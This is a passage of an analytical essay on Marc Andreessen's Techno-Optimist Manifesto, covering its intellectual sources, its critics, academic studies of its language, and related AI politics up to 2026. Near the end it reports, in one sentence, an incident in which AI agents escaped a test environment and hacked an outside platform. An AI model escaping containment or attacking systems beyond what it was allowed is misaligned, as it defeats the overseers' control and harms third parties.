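Among the ideas the manifesto lists as enemies, Andreessen argues at any length only against the precautionary principle, the rule that society should restrict a possibly dangerous activity before anyone has proved the harm. He says it would have prevented almost all progress since people first used fire. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more careful version of this complaint. He argues that the principle, taken strictly, forbids everything, because doing nothing is risky too. That is a good reason to compare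 the risks on both sides, but it doesn't justify ignoring one of them. Andreessen also says the principle was invented to stop nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, where air pollution was a major concern.

The manifesto lists "trust and safety" as an enemy, which looks strange because the term is the industry's name for the work of keeping fraud, threats and child abuse images off online services. Andreessen's June essay probably explains why. As Fortune's *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen* (2023) reported, he compared AI guardrails with content moderation on social media. He feared that rules against a few terrible things would expand until a small elite decided what an AI could say. That is a reasonable worry about censorship, but it has little to do with whether an AI could help someone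 build a weapon.

Andreessen writes that "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas", so it is also wrong to say that he calls AI safety researchers his enemies. But he doesn't stick to this distinction very well. A few lines later he opposes experts who are "delusional, unelected, and unaccountable", and he says that people "captured" by the bad ideas suffer from "ressentiment", Nietzsche's word for the bitterness of the weak when they turn it into a morality that condemns the strong. Andreessen offers no evidence for this diagnosis, and a bitter person can still be right about AI. It is also hard to reconcile his claim that his enemies are not bad people with his claim that deaths caused by slowing AI are a form of murder.

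### What Andreessen took from e/acc and Nick Land

Much of this comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. Its name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to find the best ways of doing good and has put a lot of effort into AI risk. The earliest known reference to e/acc is a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous writers, including @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. In December 2023, after the manifesto came out, Forbes identified @BasedBeffJezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google.

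The two accounts set out the movement's principles in a July 2022 post, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from physics that the universe favors forms of life that capture and use more energy, and conclude that civilization should expand and use as much energy as it can. They see technology and capital as a single force that nobody can stop, and they distrust any central authority that tries to direct it. They also declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence doesn't have to be human, or even alive in the ordinary sense. Supporters generally consider the risk of extinction from AI negligible, and think that many AIs competing in a market would be safer than a few under government control.

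Andreessen didn't hide the connection. 404 Media noted that he had "e/acc" in his Twitter name and linked to both accounts in the manifesto. They come first among his "patron saints", but only because the list is alphabetical and the @ sign sorts before the letter A. He also shares the movement's love of energy, and wants to raise everyone's energy consumption to the level of the developed world and then multiply it by a thousand.

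Andreessen's reasons differ from those of the e/acc founders, though. He argues from wages, prices and living standards, and doesn't appeal to the will of the universe. He wants more people, whom he calls "the ultimate resource", while the founders would accept successors who weren't people. And if the founders are right that nobody can stop technology and capital, it's not clear why Andreessen should worry so much about people who want to slow them down.

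The same difference separates Andreessen from Nick Land, the British philosopher whose "techno-capital machine" he borrows. In the 1990s Land described capitalism as a force with its own direction that was using human beings and would eventually leave them behind. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote in *Meltdown* (1994). Andreessen keeps the machine but reverses the outcome, writing, "The techno-capital machine works for us. All the machines work for us."

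He gives no argument for this, and his description of the machine makes it harder to believe. He says it works like natural selection, with the most productive ideas winning. Natural selection favors whatever reproduces best, whether or not that is good for anyone. Markets have served people fairly well so far, partly because companies needed them as workers and customers. If AI can eventually do most of the work, companies will need people less, and Andreessen would have to explain why the machine would keep serving them.

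## How the manifesto was received and used in politics

Within days, the manifesto won praise from Tobias Lütke, co-founder of the e-commerce company Shopify; Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase; and the investor Steven Sinofsky. The economics blogger Noah Smith also endorsed it. In his Noahpinion post *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, he welcomed an "uncompromising blast of techno-accelerationism" after "the gloomy 2010s", though he wanted to restate the idea in his own words. Smith dates the gloom about fifty years later than Andreessen does.

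Conservatives were divided. In *For Whom Shall We Build?*, Levin (2024) found "a lot to appreciate" in the manifesto and thought it mostly resisted utopian temptations. A critic in The American Mind, a conservative journal, accused Andreessen of arguing with an imaginary opponent and of never specifying what he means by "technology", though Andreessen does specify it, as "new knowledge, new tools". The critic also complained, fairly, that he neglects darker examples such as nuclear missiles. The manifesto's one direct mention of nuclear weapons is a 1953 quotation that calls them "our main shield".

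In his 2024 book *On the Edge*, the statistician Nate Silver counted about 108 statements in the manifesto and agreed with 84 percent of them. He thought others were exaggerated, and he rejected Andreessen's accelerationism where AI might threaten human existence. His tally gives "We believe in the truth" the same weight as the claim that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder if the AI was blocked, so a reader can agree with nearly all of the manifesto and still reject its position on AI safety.

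### The critics

The *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein called the manifesto "reactionary futurism" because it combines a bleak view of modern society with a glowing vision of the future. New Savanna's *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism* (2023) quotes the column at length. Klein granted that regulators had been too heavy-handed with nuclear power and that the left often undervalues individual achievement, but he asked why Andreessen doesn't mention the great advances in solar, wind and battery power. He guessed that Andreessen left them out because public policy helped produce them, and mentioning them would mean crediting people the manifesto treats as villains.

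Klein also predicted that treating so much of society with contempt would "turn people against the politics and policies of growth".

In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell called the manifesto "an apostolic credo for the Religion of Progress" and one of the most significant statements of Silicon Valley ideology. In an essay for The Economist, republished on Programmable Mutter as *The Singularity is Nigh!*, he described the AI debate as a schism between "warring cults", so he wasn't siding with those who fear that AI will cause human extinction. The religious comparison suits a text that repeats "We believe" so often. It's also a little awkward for Andreessen, who writes that the ultimate moral defense of markets is that they divert people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions". However, the comparison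 doesn't show that the manifesto's beliefs are false.

Many critics suspected self-interest. The headline on Adam Lashinsky's *Washington Post* column described the manifesto as "a self-serving cry for help". Farrell's version of the charge, quoted in Jabberwocking's *Progress is good*, is more useful. He called the manifesto's religion "a prosperity gospel for venture capitalists", in which profits and progress point in exactly the same direction. People can check that claim whatever Andreessen's motives are. The coal industry was profitable for a long time while its smoke was killing people, so profits and progress don't always go together.

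Other critics objected that Andreessen had taken over a label they wanted. An article in Fortune (2023) called his optimism "more like blind faith" and quoted the AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus as saying, "I am a techno-optimist, too." Marcus added that long-term optimism doesn't require ignoring risks. The physicist Mark Buchanan, another self-described optimist, made a similar point in *Nature Physics* in 2024. He cited research on safer plastics and better recycling, which involves new technology but also falls under "sustainability", one of the enemies listed in the manifesto.

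Neil Chilson defended the manifesto in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism*. He argued that a manifesto should rally believers and provoke opponents into revealing themselves, and that its purpose "is not to persuade." He therefore considered the angry reviews a success, writing that "it triggers all the right people."

This defense excuses too much, because if praise and outrage both count as success, the manifesto could fail only by being ignored. Andreessen also sets himself a different task near the end, where he promises to "explain" to people captured by bad ideas that their fears are unwarranted, and that requires giving reasons.

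### The line from Marinetti

Chilson did find one "unforced error". In the part headed "Becoming Technological Supermen", Andreessen paraphrases what he calls "a manifesto of a different time and place". It is Marinetti's 1909 *Manifesto of Futurism*. The two passages are very close (translations of the Italian vary slightly, and Artefacts of Writing's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited* (2025) quotes the version of the last line below):

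| Marinetti, 1909 | Andreessen, 2023 |
|---|---|
| "There is no longer beauty except in the struggle." | "Beauty exists only in struggle." |
| "No more masterpieces without an aggressive character." | "There is no masterpiece that has not an aggressive character." |
| "Poetry must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown" | "Technology must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown" |

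Andreessen's main change to the line is to replace "poetry" with "technology," which makes it more literal, because a machine, unlike a poem, can be used in a physical assault.

Ten years after his Futurist Manifesto, Marinetti co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto, an early platform for Mussolini's movement. Some readers therefore see an affinity with fascism in Andreessen's text, which borrows a line from Marinetti. Other parts of the text also support this reading. Andreessen lists Marinetti as a patron saint, writes "We are not victims, we are conquerors", calls humans "the apex predator" and ends his list of enemies with Nietzsche's contemptible Last Man.

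Andreessen's stated politics are at odds with fascism. He names authoritarianism, statism and collectivism as enemies and supports free speech. He says that technologically strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace", and he calls technology "the ultimate open society" because it is open to people of any race, religion or national origin. He values markets partly because they keep people from raising armies, while Marinetti glorified war. Without a strong state, a nation placed above its citizens or a love of war, the manifesto is hardly a fascist program. It is fairer to say that Andreessen borrowed the Futurists' swagger and either didn't mind or didn't consider that it led Marinetti to fascism.

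Andreessen praises democracy in only one paragraph, and that paragraph is about national strength. He doesn't discuss what should happen when voters want to slow a technology down.

Chilson's own objection is that the manifesto is inconsistent. He sees in Marinetti what the political scientist James C. Scott called "high modernism", a confidence that experts can clear away the past and rebuild society and human nature from first principles. Andreessen claims to hold the opposite view, which he takes from the economist Thomas Sowell and describes as "taking people as they are". Yet a few lines later he wants people to work at "deliberately and systematically transforming ourselves" into the kind who can advance technology. Andreessen could answer that people may choose to change themselves without a planner forcing them, but he doesn't make that argument in the manifesto.

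### Two studies of the manifesto's language

Two academic papers from 2025 examined the manifesto more systematically. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked for excessive trust in technology's superiority in the writings of the "AI executive elite". Pérez-Urbina identified 19 executives and investors, collected 32 of their texts and kept two by each of the seven who had written most substantially on the subject. The 14 texts date from 2017 to 2025 and include the manifesto and Andreessen's June 2023 essay.

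Pérez-Urbina then labeled individual sentences. One set of codes covers beliefs, such as that technology drives progress or will bring a utopian future. Another covers responses to worries about AI, such as admitting a risk or dismissing it. Each code counts for one or two points per thousand words, for or against the doctrine, and the totals give two scores:

- Adherence is the "for" total minus the "against" total.
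- Balance is the smaller total divided by the sum of both. It runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one.

A text with 10 points for the doctrine and 5 against would have an adherence of 5 and a balance of 0.33.

Both of Andreessen's texts scored as extreme cases of one-sided support. The manifesto also dismissed concerns more often than any other text, and Pérez-Urbina describes it as the only one of the 14 that acknowledges none. In the other 13, the writers admitted some risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a technical fix. The elite disagreed about the doctrine, and a 2023 text by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, scored strongly against it.

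The finding that the manifesto is one-sided is hard to dispute, and most readers could see it without a formula. The exact scores are less reliable. Pérez-Urbina counts a counterargument against a concern as support for the doctrine, so a writer who gives a good reason not to worry scores as more doctrinaire than one who says nothing. A technical solution adds two points for the doctrine, which would raise the scores of much AI safety research. Pérez-Urbina warns that the scores are rough guides and don't measure anyone's beliefs.

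The claim that Andreessen acknowledges no concerns is also slightly too strong, since he does concede that machines take some choices away from people.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the manifesto with texts from two rival camps. The first, *The Problem* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity. The second is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies harms that AI already causes, especially to marginalized people. The paper examines the future each group wants, its social values, its view of science and its view of how much people can still change.

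| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoped-for future | Humanity survives | Growth and abundance | Justice for marginalized communities |
| Who should act | Governments, together | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Communities and grassroots groups |
| What to do about AI | Build an international "off switch" | Go faster | Refuse harmful systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev quote the phrase "the glory of human ambition" as evidence that Andreessen sees technology as a redemptive force. They conclude that each of the three groups they discuss treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its preferred remedy, and that this view narrows the choices governments consider.

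"Fixed unless people act" is an odd use of "fixed," since a doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking or die young isn't a fatalist. Oldenburg and Papyshev's stronger criticism is that each group recognizes only one remedy. This is true of Andreessen, who hardly discusses what a useful AI rule would look like. With only one text per camp, the study can't show how typical any of them is. Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar thinking in President Donald Trump's 2025 order on "removing barriers" to American AI leadership, but they say they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers.

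### Little Tech, Trump and the super PACs

The manifesto's political influence is also uncertain. Andreessen called techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", which Meyer disputed the next day. Nine months later Andreessen was campaigning for a presidential candidate, but that doesn't show that the manifesto influenced his decision or anyone else's.

*The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), a statement of 5 July 2024 on behalf of start-ups, most clearly continues the manifesto's argument. It calls bad government policies "the #1 threat to Little Tech" and American technology supremacy "a first class political issue". The manifesto had already argued that America's economic, cultural and military strength flows from its technology, and the agenda added a reason to choose candidates.

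Later that month the two founders explained on a podcast why they were backing Trump. They said they would support anyone who supported their agenda, and complained about President Joe Biden's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and antitrust. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt doubted this account. He pointed out that Andreessen sits on the board of Meta, which is not a little company, and that the founders spent much of the podcast offended that Biden wouldn't meet them. The *New York Times* reported another motive, Biden's proposed minimum income tax on billionaires. Any of these motives could have moved Andreessen toward Trump even if he had not written the manifesto.

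The choice is also ironic, because when Chilson defended the manifesto in 2023, he cited the slogan "Make America Great Again" as an example of America's backward-looking pessimism.

Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 with $100 million. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. Its funders included a16z and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, says its organizers copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that a16z had also funded. Fairshake had spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 and $10 million against the Senate candidate Katie Porter. Piper thinks those defeats scared many politicians away from regulating cryptocurrency.

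The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that by May 2026 a16z and its founders had put $115 million into the midterm elections, more than Elon Musk or George Soros. Quoting the *New York Times*, it listed $50 million for Leading the Future, $47.5 million for Fairshake since the 2024 election and $12 million for Trump's super PAC. Leading the Future and Fairshake back both Democrats and Republicans, so the firm was buying influence in both parties.

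Leading the Future's targets included Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had co-sponsored a bill to regulate AI. Bores gained support after the attacks began. Piper argues that most voters didn't care about cryptocurrency, so the industry could punish its critics cheaply with ads, but many Americans now care intensely about AI. That fits polls in which far more people think AI is moving too fast than too slowly. But Piper wrote this in June 2026, months before the midterms, and one candidate's rise is weak evidence about a national campaign.

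The spending links the manifesto to electoral politics through its author. There is less evidence of a link through its ideas. On 1 January 2026 a16z reposted a 2023 podcast, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2026), and praised the essay for challenging "the prevailing pessimistic narrative". Andreessen has also kept using the manifesto's argument about work, where he wrote that job growth "can continue forever". In spring 2026, amid layoffs at Meta and other companies, he called stories of AI job losses "all fake" and predicted a "massive jobs boom".

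Andreessen then made that case harder to sell. On Joe Rogan's podcast in May 2026, he praised AI workers for never getting drunk, sick or high, and added that they never file HR complaints. Common Dreams reported anger from both the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna and the conservative writer James Lindsay, who was tired of "anti-human tech weirdos". The reaction was a small example of what Klein had predicted in 2023, that contempt would turn people against growth.

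### Violence, a forced withdrawal and calls to slow down

The dispute became more bitter in spring 2026, after an attack on OpenAI's Sam Altman. AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026). They included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes superintelligent AI would kill everyone and said that "only law can prevent extinction". Andreessen nevertheless blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" and said they bear "moral and legal responsibility" for their followers' violence.

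The "cult" label wasn't new, but the accusation fits badly with Andreessen's claim in the manifesto that his enemies are ideas, since ideas can't bear legal responsibility. By his own principle, he could also be held responsible for violence, because writing that slowing AI is a form of murder gives an unstable reader a reason to attack a regulator. It would be wrong to blame Andreessen for such an attack if he never called for one, and it would be wrong to blame people who warn about extinction for the same reason.

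In June, the administration Andreessen had supported intervened in AI more forcefully than most of the campaigners he opposed had managed to. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. By the manifesto's reasoning, this intervention caused deaths. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) described the arrangement as licensing in practice. Masnick, whose headline that month was "Trump Is Shutting Down AI," took the intervention as proof that the venture capitalists had wanted access and power all along. He may be right, or they may have expected looser regulation of AI and misjudged Trump.

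Then, in September 2026, the heads of AI companies began asking to slow down. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman and Musk agreed with him within hours, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Amodei wanted more time between major advances, rather than a halt, so that companies could test each model properly. He cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

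This fits poorly with the manifesto's portrayal of the people who want to slow technology down as mostly credentialed experts, bureaucrats and heirs of Communism, "disconnected from the real world". Amodei and Altman run two of the companies building the most advanced AI, and a16z had reportedly invested in Altman's. It is also awkward for Leading the Future, because one of its main funders, Brockman, is president of Altman's company. Brockman's and Altman's views could still be consistent if both prefer that companies slow down voluntarily, without new laws.

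Andreessen's earlier writing contains a serious objection to pacing. He lists regulatory capture and cartels among his enemies, and his suspicion of "Bootleggers" also applies, because a company in the lead has an obvious reason to want everyone to slow down.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the suspicion but disagrees with Andreessen about almost everything else. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked for the race to slow down, and he doesn't think the industry should police itself. But he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, and he wants regulation to change what companies gain by hurrying. Andreessen sees competition as the remedy for careless companies, while Amodei, who has to compete, says it is part of what makes them careless.
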